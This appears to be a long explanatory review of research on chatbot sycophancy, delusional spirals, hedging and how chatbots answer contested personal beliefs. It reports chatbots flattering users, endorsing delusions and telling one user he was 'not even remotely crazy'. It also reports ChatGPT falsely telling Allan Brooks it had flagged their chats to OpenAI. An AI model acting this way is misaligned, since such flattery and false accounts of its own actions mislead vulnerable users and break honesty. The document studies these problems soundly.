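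A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message for 28 behaviours. Human raters then reviewed a sample of 20 messages for each behaviour. The table gives the average share of a user's chatbot messages that showed each behaviour, and how many of the flagged messages in that sample a majority of raters confirmed.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flags that raters confirmed |
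|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Dismissed contrary evidence | 2.7% | No flags in the check |

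So the chatbot endorsed a delusion in roughly three of every ten messages. The figures for grand significance and misrepresented abilities are much less reliable. If raters confirmed only 4 in 13 of all the flags for grand significance, the true share would be about 12 per cent, not 37.5, although the check is too small to establish this.

The list has no item for escalation, but Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased and extended what the user had said and told the user the idea had grand implications. In one log, a user tried to test a belief about AI sentience by citing articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. The user gave the chatbot's word more weight than that of their acquaintances, though the log alone doesn't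 show why.

Perceived objectivity may not have been the reason. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed a bond with it, whether as friends, partners or lovers. The machine heuristic probably explains little here, because these users had stopped regarding the chatbot as an ordinary machine. One came to see it as omniscient and sacred, which is a different kind of authority from a neutral expert's. Users who thought they had made discoveries in physics may have relied more on its apparent expertise. Moore and colleagues did not measure authority, so we can't tell from the logs how much either kind of trust contributed.

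These records also cannot show how much of this behaviour is specific to delusional conversations, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. The chatbot may affirm those users in 65 per cent of its messages too. Moore was cautious about causes in an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

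Nobody knows how common such spirals are. Chandra and colleagues note that the Human Line Project, a support organisation that supplied some of the 19 logs, had documented almost 300 cases. The count covers people who came forward, so it can't be turned into a rate.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He had no history of mental illness. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over the next 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

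Brooks had doubts throughout. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript for the *New York Times* and found that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

He was sensible to check, but he kept asking ChatGPT, whose claims he needed to check. If ChatGPT would have reassured him whether or not the formula worked, each reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 1, and even fifty of them gave him no evidence that it worked. It is easy to mistake such reassurances for weak but independent evidence. Someone who gives each one a ratio of only 1.5 will multiply his odds by more than 600 million after fifty of them.

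ChatGPT also misled Brooks about its own actions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the logs and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and wrongly told Brooks that it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, on *Fortune*'s Chinese site). Brooks could not check this. Such a claim can be especially convincing because a user may reasonably assume that a chatbot knows what it has just done.

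At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to experts and government agencies, but hardly any answered, which added to his doubts. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it replied that the discovery wasn't real after all, and he stopped believing in it.

ChatGPT's reassurances kept Brooks believing in the formula until Gemini's answer helped change his mind. He evidently still took a chatbot's opinion seriously after three weeks of being misled by one. He was right to give Gemini's answer more weight than ChatGPT's reassurances, because a flattering chatbot would have been unlikely to give it. Someone who had learned to ignore all chatbots would have ignored it too. But a blunt reply from a mathematician might have worked at least as well, and Brooks never got one while he believed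 in the formula.

Gemini probably helped Brooks because it received his claim in a fresh conversation, without three weeks of enthusiastic messages before it, and not simply because it was the more honest product. When Hill and Freedman later had Gemini and Claude take over Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT at various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, gave a likely reason in the same investigation. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) summarises her as saying that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have become absurd. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that, in a different test, Gemini was among the chatbots that encouraged the delusions of a simulated user who showed symptoms of psychosis.

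This is one man's story, and reporters chose it because it was extraordinary. Brooks is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), so he has a stake in how people understand the story, although the transcript supports the main events. His story also isn't independent of the chat-log study, because he helped Moore and colleagues find participants.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues proposed in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that chatbots can strengthen a user's suspicions through repeated agreement. Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot builds on it because it tends to agree and adapts to what it has already been told. The user takes the reply as confirmation and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot builds on again. The researchers argue that people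 with mental illness are at particular risk because they may find it harder to test beliefs against reality and may have fewer people around them who would object.

Authority would speed up this loop, since a user who trusts the chatbot more will change their beliefs more with each reply. But the loop doesn't require it. A lonely person who thinks of the chatbot as a companion, and not an especially clever one, could spiral in the same way if nobody else is there to disagree. The simulated spirals discussed earlier also needed only a user who updated their beliefs based on what the chatbot reported.

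Clinicians disagree about how much the chatbot contributes. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported what they called new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. She came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. James MacCabe, who researches psychosis at King's College London, objects to the term "AI psychosis" because the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis.

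Larger collections of cases have the same difficulty. Sidse Godske Olsen, Østergaard and a colleague searched psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but we can't tell from the notes which of them would have become ill anyway. A sceptic can argue that an emerging illness takes its content from whatever technology is around, since people had delusions about machines long before chatbots. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. One reply is that chatbots actually answer people, which Tausk's patients could only imagine their machine doing.

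### Ordinary users over several weeks

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice will never have a delusion, so the woman's case is better compared with studies of ordinary users. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. About three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had discussed less personal matters with the model.

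That is a high rate of compliance, but it is weak evidence that participants saw GPT-4o as an authority. Participants reported their own behaviour, nobody in the trial received the same advice from a person, and people readily follow suggestions that are easy or that they already had in mind. A participant advised to go to bed earlier, for example, may have done so because it was obviously a good idea. The trial also did not separate advice that confirmed what people already wanted to do from other advice.

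*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment that did vary how much the chatbot agreed with people. The flattering chatbot left people less satisfied with their interactions with other people, though it didn't make them more certain of their views. This dissatisfaction could build up slowly as people get used to quick and unfailing sympathy.

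## Do people heed a chatbot's expressions of doubt?

If people give a chatbot's agreement too much weight, one possible remedy is for the chatbot to hedge, which means showing that it is unsure with wording such as "I have only heard your side". Hedges can be limited to doubtful answers, whereas a warning banner is the same for every conversation. In experiments with factual questions, hedges make people more cautious, but they remove only part of a chatbot's influence. Chatbots also often hedge in the wrong places.

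### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a source useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella. A useful source must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination.

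A chatbot's confidence can mean three things. Its internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model calculates as it produces text, such as 46 per cent for option C on a multiple-choice question. Its stated confidence is what it writes, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "90 per cent". Perceived confidence is how likely readers think it is that the answer is right. Readers see only the words, so they can't respond to a low internal probability unless the words reflect it.

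*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared internal and stated confidence in 23 versions of openly available models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by their hedging phrases and then the percentages they wrote. Asking the models to hedge also worsened the calibration of their internal probabilities, which differed from their real accuracy by an average of 11 points when they simply answered and 28 points when they hedged. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better.

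These results apply poorly to a verdict on a quarrel, where the model has no list of options to choose from. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options from their questions, the internal measure was off by 54 points and the hedges by 49. In free text, the probability of each word depends on how natural the wording is as well as whether the claim is true. A model can give "right" a probability near 1 after "you were" without having any basis for the verdict.

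### What readers think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the gap between models' internal confidence in their answers and people's confidence in those answers. In their first experiments, 122 Americans read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

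| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did little better than chance at telling them apart. These readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

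In further experiments with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers had much less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare statement of about nine words. If the same is true of personal advice, three orderly paragraphs about the quarrel will seem sounder to the woman than one sentence, even if the extra text has no bearing on who was right.

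Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation, since the hedges participants saw were unrelated to the model's confidence and the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to answer the questions themselves. Matched hedges helped them judge the model better but did not make their own answers more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you have no better one. The woman is in a stronger position because she knows her sister and can phone her.

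### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges change what people do. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. In two groups, a random half of the replies began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the internet.

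| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The experiment is better evidence that hedging matters than that either form of hedge, first-person or impersonal, works better than the other. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and unhedged replies are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more. It cut agreement from 84.7 to 70.9 per cent, while the first-person hedge cut it from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent, which was not significant.

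By a rough calculation, hedged replies also kept more than half of their influence. Agreement was 22.5 points higher when people saw the AI's replies without hedges than when they had no AI, and 12 to 15 points higher when the replies were hedged.

Because the hedges were random, participants couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet themselves for 34 per cent of hedged replies and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. People without the AI did so for 93 per cent of questions and were the most accurate.

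The experiment also gives some idea of whether hedges change people's beliefs or only their opinion of the chatbot. On a five-point scale, first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answer by 0.44, but in their own final answer by only 0.16. For impersonal hedges, the drops were 0.30 and 0.18. People who had checked an answer had grounds to be surer of it, which justifies some of the difference between the two measures. Still, the smaller drops are the relevant ones for validation, which affects people's confidence in their own views.

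In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the wording mattered far more. People relied on 88 per cent of answers that began "I'm sure it's" but only 4 per cent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The two experiments measured reliance differently, but the content of the replies probably also contributed to the difference. The trivia replies contained only the opening phrase and an answer, while the medical replies also gave reasons and links. A hedge may have much less effect when a persuasive explanation follows it.

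### Hedging the right answers

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. If it hedges on 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, a hedged answer is 33 per cent likely to be right and an unhedged one 86 per cent. If it hedges on all 100, a hedged answer is 70 per cent likely to be right, the same as if the chatbot never hedged.

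*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when hedges appeared only on an AI partner's wrong answers, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59 to 34 per cent, and their acceptance of right answers did not change significantly. Real systems can't identify exactly which of their answers are wrong. In another condition, the researchers used the system's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, and 69 per cent of the hedges fell on wrong answers.

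| Type of answer | Accepted without hedging | Accepted when the system chose where to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |

The study was too small for firm conclusions about this condition, and its main comparisons were not significant. But the pattern suggests that when hedging is imperfect, people may reject good answers that carry a hedge and take the absence of a hedge as a sign that an answer is sound. If a chatbot hedges when a woman asks about her father's medicines but not when she asks about her sister's motives in a quarrel, she could think the second answer is safer to trust.

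More detailed signals of uncertainty don't necessarily help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking it for the answer as a whole lowered their confidence in their own final answers. Marking it for the relationships the answer described also lowered their confidence, but made them click fewer links and search the web less. People seem to have deferred to the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking.

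### What chatbots' hedges lack

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that chatbots should express doubt more as people do. By "anthropomimetic" they mean imitating how people communicate uncertainty, without trying to make the chatbot seem more human. They want a model to use the same phrase for the same degree of doubt, adapt its wording to the listener, and explain why it is unsure.

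Existing models often express uncertainty inconsistently. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, changing only the roles that the model and the user played. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both ways. These changes in hedging mostly reflected the social situation rather than the model's knowledge. Across settings, some models' stated percentages differed from their actual accuracy by up to 44 points.

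People do this too, hedging to be polite to a boss. But a listener can usually recognise politeness in someone she knows, and a model's habits are harder to learn if they change with the setting. Ulmer and colleagues also cite evidence that a user's own uncertainty influences the model's. If that happens when users ask about a quarrel, a woman who sounds certain she was right will get fewer hedges than one who sounds unsure, although she may need them more. Distress could have a similar effect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or a user's words are anxious.

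Percentages are less vague than words, but they can be less accurate. People use "possible" for anything from 17 to 89 per cent, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, and speakers of different languages read comparable hedges differently. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, for instance, Japanese speakers gave high-certainty phrases lower ratings than speakers of the other languages did. The models in that study tended to give multiples of five, and their percentages were worse calibrated than their words. Ulmer and colleagues warn that readers may take a percentage for a measurement. A user who reads "There is a 73 per cent chance that you were right" may assume that the figure was calculated from data.

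Training is part of the problem. Ulmer and colleagues describe evidence that the reward models used in training score plain statements above hedged ones, probably because human raters preferred them. Developers can train models to hedge better, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training on a set of exam questions raised a model's discrimination score on similar questions from 57 to 72 per cent, while training on mathematics problems raised the same score only to 59 per cent. Neither kind of training seems likely to teach a model when to express doubt about families.

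Some methods of training models to express uncertainty could even make flattery sound more certain. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples many answers to the same question, measures how consistently the model makes each claim, and trains it to add a matching hedge. This makes sense for a trivia question on which the model alternates between two answers. But if a sycophantic model tells the woman in 98 of 100 samples that she was right, the method would train it to say so with near certainty, because the wording reflects only how consistently the model agrees with her.

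### How hedges fail

Readers learn to skip familiar boilerplate such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information," and they lose little by skipping it, because it appears under every reply. Making people read a disclaimer may not be enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up disclaimers in an experiment with 669 writers. Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimers, some of which warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The disclaimers did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

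A caveat can also come too late, as in "You were right to protect your peace, though of course I only know your side." The chatbot has already given its verdict, and the caveat doesn't withdraw it. The experiments on hedging provide little evidence about caveats that follow the answer. Kim and colleagues replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge, and Steyvers and colleagues also put theirs at the start, so in both cases readers saw the doubt before or together with the answer. The order may matter more than the warmth of the endorsement, since the evidence that warmth makes readers overlook a caveat is weak. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm manner had no significant effect on trust, and by itself it made an assistant less persuasive.

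Some hedged sentences still express agreement. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues counted phrases such as "Your intuition about this seems reasonable" as sycophantic agreement when they implicitly validated a questionable belief. The word "seems" makes the sentence sound careful, but someone looking for approval will still read it as approval.

Expressions of doubt may raise trust in a chatbot instead of lowering it. "I could be wrong, but I want to be honest with you" may make it sound like a sincere adviser. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and quotes one whose confidence rose because a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. That is an anecdote, and the survey's ratings are hard to interpret because participants rated the influence of "the disclaimer" at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, compared with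 between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one.

Studies with larger samples have found less benefit from modesty. In the medical experiment, hedges did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought the system was, and first-person hedges made them less willing to use it. A few participants suspected that the system hedged to look thoughtful or to avoid liability, and someone who takes "I'm not sure" for legal caution has no reason to doubt the answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which, once listeners learned that a speaker was wrong, those who had hedged kept more credibility than those who had sounded confident. A chatbot that confidently misjudges a quarrel will seldom lose credibility this way, because the user rarely finds out.

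Finally, a chatbot can express as much doubt about settled questions as about open ones. If it says "There are different views on whether strong painkillers can confuse older people," it presents a well-established side effect as a matter of opinion, like whether the woman should have hung up. Readers sometimes notice this. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), some people who explained why they disliked AI answers about politics complained of one-sidedness, and others complained of a "both sides" framing where the evidence was lopsided. A reader who has seen a chatbot hedge on a settled fact also has less reason to heed its doubt when it guesses about her sister.

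### Facts, missing information and values

"I'm not sure" can refer to quite different problems, and the woman should respond to each differently.

| What the chatbot is unsure about | A hedge that names it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "I'm not certain this medicine is making your father drowsy." | Asking his pharmacist |
| Missing information | "I don't know what your sister thought she had promised." | Asking her sister |
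| A disagreement over values | "People disagree about whether it's ever acceptable to hang up on family." | Deciding what she thinks is right |

Calibration works best for facts, because someone can check how often the answers are right. Researchers could extend it to missing information by giving a chatbot one side of many disputes, recording its confidence in each verdict, and then adding the other side. Of the verdicts it was 80 per cent sure of, about 80 per cent should stay the same. This would test whether its confidence accounts for the missing side, although a verdict could stay the same and still be unfair.

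Nobody can score a pure disagreement over values this way. "I'm 70 per cent sure that you were right" might mean that seven people in ten would side with her. A survey could test that forecast, but a majority can be wrong about what she owes her sister. Giving a percentage would make a moral judgement look like a measurement, and so make the chatbot seem more objective.

Almost all the experiments on hedging concern facts, and most participants had no stake in the answer. Someone who doesn't know whether a drug has a certain side effect can take "I'm not sure" as a reason to look it up. The woman already has an opinion, and she could accept that the chatbot is unsure without becoming any less sure herself, as with the warnings about flattery.

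In personal conversations the chatbot may not hedge at all. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used AI for emotional support, found that chatbots often gave advice in assertive terms, calling it "the truth" or an "Objective Evaluation". One told a participant that it had seen many people in the same situation and that their abusers had found none of them. The chatbot had no such experience, yet a person might rely on that claim when deciding how carefully to hide. The researchers suggest that such language may have helped make the chatbots seem objective and unbiased.

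Hedges could work better on personal questions than on medical ones. The participants who doubted an AI's medical answer usually had no knowledge of their own to fall back on, but the woman was on the phone call. A hedge such as "I don't know what your sister said just before you hung up" directs her to something she can remember, and the memory may change her mind even if the chatbot's doubt doesn't. None of these experiments compared a specific hedge like this with a general "I could be wrong".

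## How should a chatbot answer when asked to confirm a contested personal belief?

When a woman asks a chatbot, "I was right to hang up on her, wasn't I?", she is asking about several things at once, including what her sister had promised, why the sister stayed away, and whether hanging up was acceptable. The chatbot has good grounds for an opinion on some of these questions but not others. Its reply should separate them, confirm what it has grounds to confirm, and tell her what would change the answer.

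### Which parts of a belief can a chatbot confirm?

All the beliefs in this table could come up in one conversation about the quarrel.

| Kind of belief | Example | What the chatbot may affirm | What it should qualify | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | "My sister promised to come on Saturday." | Whatever a reliable source or record supports | Her memory of a conversation | A message from that week |
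| Another person's motives | "She stayed away to punish me." | That her absence hurt | Any claim about what her sister was thinking | Her sister's explanation |
| Moral verdict on one's own conduct | "I was right to hang up." | What would follow if her account is complete | The verdict itself | What each of them said before she hung up |
| Religious or political conviction | "God expects children to nurse their parents." | That many believers hold this view, and why | Any suggestion that informed people all agree | A factual error in her reasons, or her own reflection |
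| Talent or identity | "I'm a natural carer." | Particular things she has done well | Predictions, diagnoses and comparisons with others | Results, or an assessment by someone qualified |

A chatbot can't check every fact that the people involved can. It can look up whether a painkiller causes confusion, and if the evidence is clear, it should give a plain answer even to a user who is sure of the opposite. But only the sisters can establish what one of them promised on the phone. If the woman pastes in a message that reads "I'll try to come on Saturday", the chatbot can tell her that this is less than a promise.

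Claims about motives need the most caution, because distorted beliefs in the Claude conversations were most often about another person's thoughts or feelings. If a chatbot tells the woman that her sister is punishing her, she has a reason not to ask her sister what happened, whereas suggesting possible explanations, such as a mix-up over dates or an old grievance, leaves her with something to find out.

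The chatbot can often make a conditional moral judgment without knowing whether the condition holds. It can reasonably say that if her sister promised to come and then laughed at her for minding, her anger was fair. It can judge some conduct without further facts. If the woman wrote that she had slapped her father to stop him shouting, the chatbot should tell her that this was wrong, however tired she was.

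A chatbot that tries to be even-handed about religion and politics risks false balance, or presenting a question as open when the evidence favors one side. It can reduce this risk by separating the factual part of a belief from the part that rests on values. If a user believes that children owe their parents care at home, the chatbot can explain why some people agree and others don't. But if she believes that vaccinations caused her father's dementia, it should say that the evidence is against this, and it doesn't need to give equal space to the case for it.

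Beliefs about talent also have a part that the chatbot can assess. If she shows it a short story about her father, it can say which scenes work, but it can't promise her a career as a writer. She usually knows her own identity best, so if she says that she has lost her faith, the chatbot has nothing to confirm. A diagnosis is different because it depends on more than her report. The chatbot can say that her poor concentration fits an attention disorder, but it should add that months of broken sleep can also cause poor concentration.

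### People who report abuse

A chatbot could do real harm by replying "I've only heard your side" to a woman who has just written that her husband hits her. She may have heard something similar from relatives who didn't want to believe her, and the reply could persuade her to stay.

The chatbot can help without deciding whether her account is accurate. It can say that nobody deserves to be hit, which is true whatever her husband's version is. It can ask whether she is safe now, tell her how to reach a domestic abuse helpline and warn her that he may be able to read the conversation on her phone. All of this is good advice if her account is accurate and does little harm if it isn't. The chatbot should not urge her to see his point of view or to confront him. It should save its caution for claims such as "he's a narcissist" or "he'll never change", which she doesn't need to get help.

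Believing every account would not protect victims either, because abusers also ask chatbots for confirmation. A man who secretly reads his wife's messages may call her a liar and ask whether he is right to keep monitoring her. If the chatbot judges the conduct he describes, it can tell him that his behaviour is controlling, even without hearing from her.

### What developers tell their models to do

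OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a rule against sycophancy. When users want feedback, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. If users attach their own opinion to a factual question, the model may sympathise with it but should not change the facts to suit them. The default on contested questions is an objective point of view, and models should help people make their own best decisions without steering them.

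Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. The document says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing. The rule against false impressions matters for sycophancy because, as Chandra and colleagues showed in simulations, a chatbot can mislead people with true statements alone. On divisive public issues, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, avoid false balance, and keep its own opinions to itself by default. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could shift opinion across society.

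The companies differ on how far a user can override these rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* (2025) lists the rules in the February 2025 version by who can override them. The rules against sycophancy and lying are "user-level", meaning they are defaults that a user can set aside. If the woman writes "just tell me I was right", OpenAI's rules leave room for the model to do so. Anthropic treats honesty as close to absolute. Under its rules, Claude could write the best case for her side if asked, but it should not sincerely tell her she was right without grounds.

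OpenAI and Anthropic also give different reasons. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* (2026) says the aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" and relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI's approach risks giving people whatever they ask for, while Anthropic's applies one company's idea of wisdom to millions of family disputes.

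The woman can still do as she likes about her sister if the chatbot declines to endorse her verdict. This answers the objection that withholding the agreement people want is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides their choices for their own good. It would be paternalistic to hide relevant information in case she misused it, or to keep raising her sister's feelings after she had decided not to call. OpenAI's guidance covers this reasonably well, saying that the model may "politely push back" if a request runs against the user's interests but should respect the user's final decision.

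Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution, Claude was calling some users' relatives "toxic" after hearing only one side.

### Three replies to the same message

Suppose the woman writes that she has looked after their father alone since the spring. Her sister promised to sit with him on Saturday and didn't come. When they spoke on Sunday, her sister told her to stop making a drama of it, and the woman hung up. She asks whether she was right.

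A sycophantic chatbot might reply:

> You were absolutely right. You've been carrying this alone for months, and your sister knows it. Hanging up was a healthy boundary. You don't owe her an apology.

Only the remark about carrying this alone comes from what she wrote. The chatbot doesn't know what her sister knows. Calling it a "healthy boundary" presents an angry moment as a considered decision, and the last sentence discourages the apology that might have ended the quarrel.

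An over-hedged reply fails in the opposite direction:

> There are many perspectives on family conflict, and as an AI I can't judge personal situations. You may or may not have been right. Communication is important, and a counsellor may be able to help.

The chatbot could send this neutral reply to anybody about any quarrel, so the user learns nothing from it about her own. The reply also leaves out useful points, such as that a broken promise would be a fair reason to be angry. She may take its neutrality as approval.

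A well-qualified reply makes specific claims and limits each of them. The table gives one, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "You sound worn out, and I can see why Saturday upset you." | It acknowledges her feelings, which she is entitled to report, without saying who was at fault. |
| "I can't tell you whether you were right to hang up, because I've only heard your side and I don't know what your sister thought she had agreed to." | It answers her question early, so that she doesn't mistake sympathy for a verdict, and it names the missing information. |
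| "If she had clearly promised and then mocked you for minding, I think your anger was fair, though you could still be sorry for cutting her off." | It commits to a judgement that depends on a stated condition. It also separates being angry with good reason from having nothing to apologise for. |
| "If she thought Saturday was only a possibility, she may feel that you hung up on her over a misunderstanding." | It gives her sister's side as a possibility, because the chatbot can't report what her sister thinks. |
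| "Is there a message from last week that shows what she said, and do you remember her last words before you hung up?" | It points to evidence that she has and the chatbot doesn't. |
| "You could also ring and ask her, without deciding first who was in the wrong." | It suggests a step that makes sense whichever of them was right, and leaves the decision to her. |

If she finds a message that reads "Promise I'll be there at ten", the chatbot should say that she had good reason to expect her sister. If the message reads "I'll try", it should say that the misunderstanding now looks more likely. Neither message would show whether she should have hung up.

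A drawback of the reply is that it is more than four times as long as the sycophantic one, and people tend to have more confidence in longer answers, whether or not those answers are better. If she wants something shorter, the second and fifth sentences contain most of its substance.

### When the user pushes back

The user may answer, "No, I was right. You don't understand." This gives the chatbot no new information, so its view of the quarrel should stay the same. If she adds that her sister had confirmed the time on Friday night, its view should change.

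In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, published in September 2026, Riyadh Alnasser and colleagues examined how models respond to pushback. They asked 14 models 210 questions, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. A scripted user then challenged each answer. The researchers distinguished six kinds of challenge.

| Target of the challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| The truth of a fact | "That's completely false." |
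| The evidence for it | "That's baseless." |
| The model's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Its fit with established knowledge | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

Most earlier tests recorded only whether a model kept its answer or changed it. For each of the 32,340 replies, Alnasser and colleagues recorded what happened to the original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

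Models kept the original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. Yet they validated the user in 85 per cent of replies, by apologising, offering praise or appearing to agree, and openly resisted in only 2 per cent. Even an apology was a weak sign that a model had changed its position, since models kept their claim in 59 per cent of replies with an apology and 68 per cent of those without.

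This makes it easy to misread a chatbot. If the woman objects and the reply begins "You're right, I'm sorry", she may think she has won the argument, even if the rest of the reply repeats the original advice. A chatbot should say explicitly whether its view has changed and, if so, why.

The models varied a great deal, and the more capable ones did not behave alike.

| Model | What stood out after a challenge |
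|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, but kept it intact 24.5 points less often than usual if the user warned that its advice could do harm |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kept its claim more often than usual if the user called a fact false (by 22.8 points) or its advice harmful (by 19.9) |
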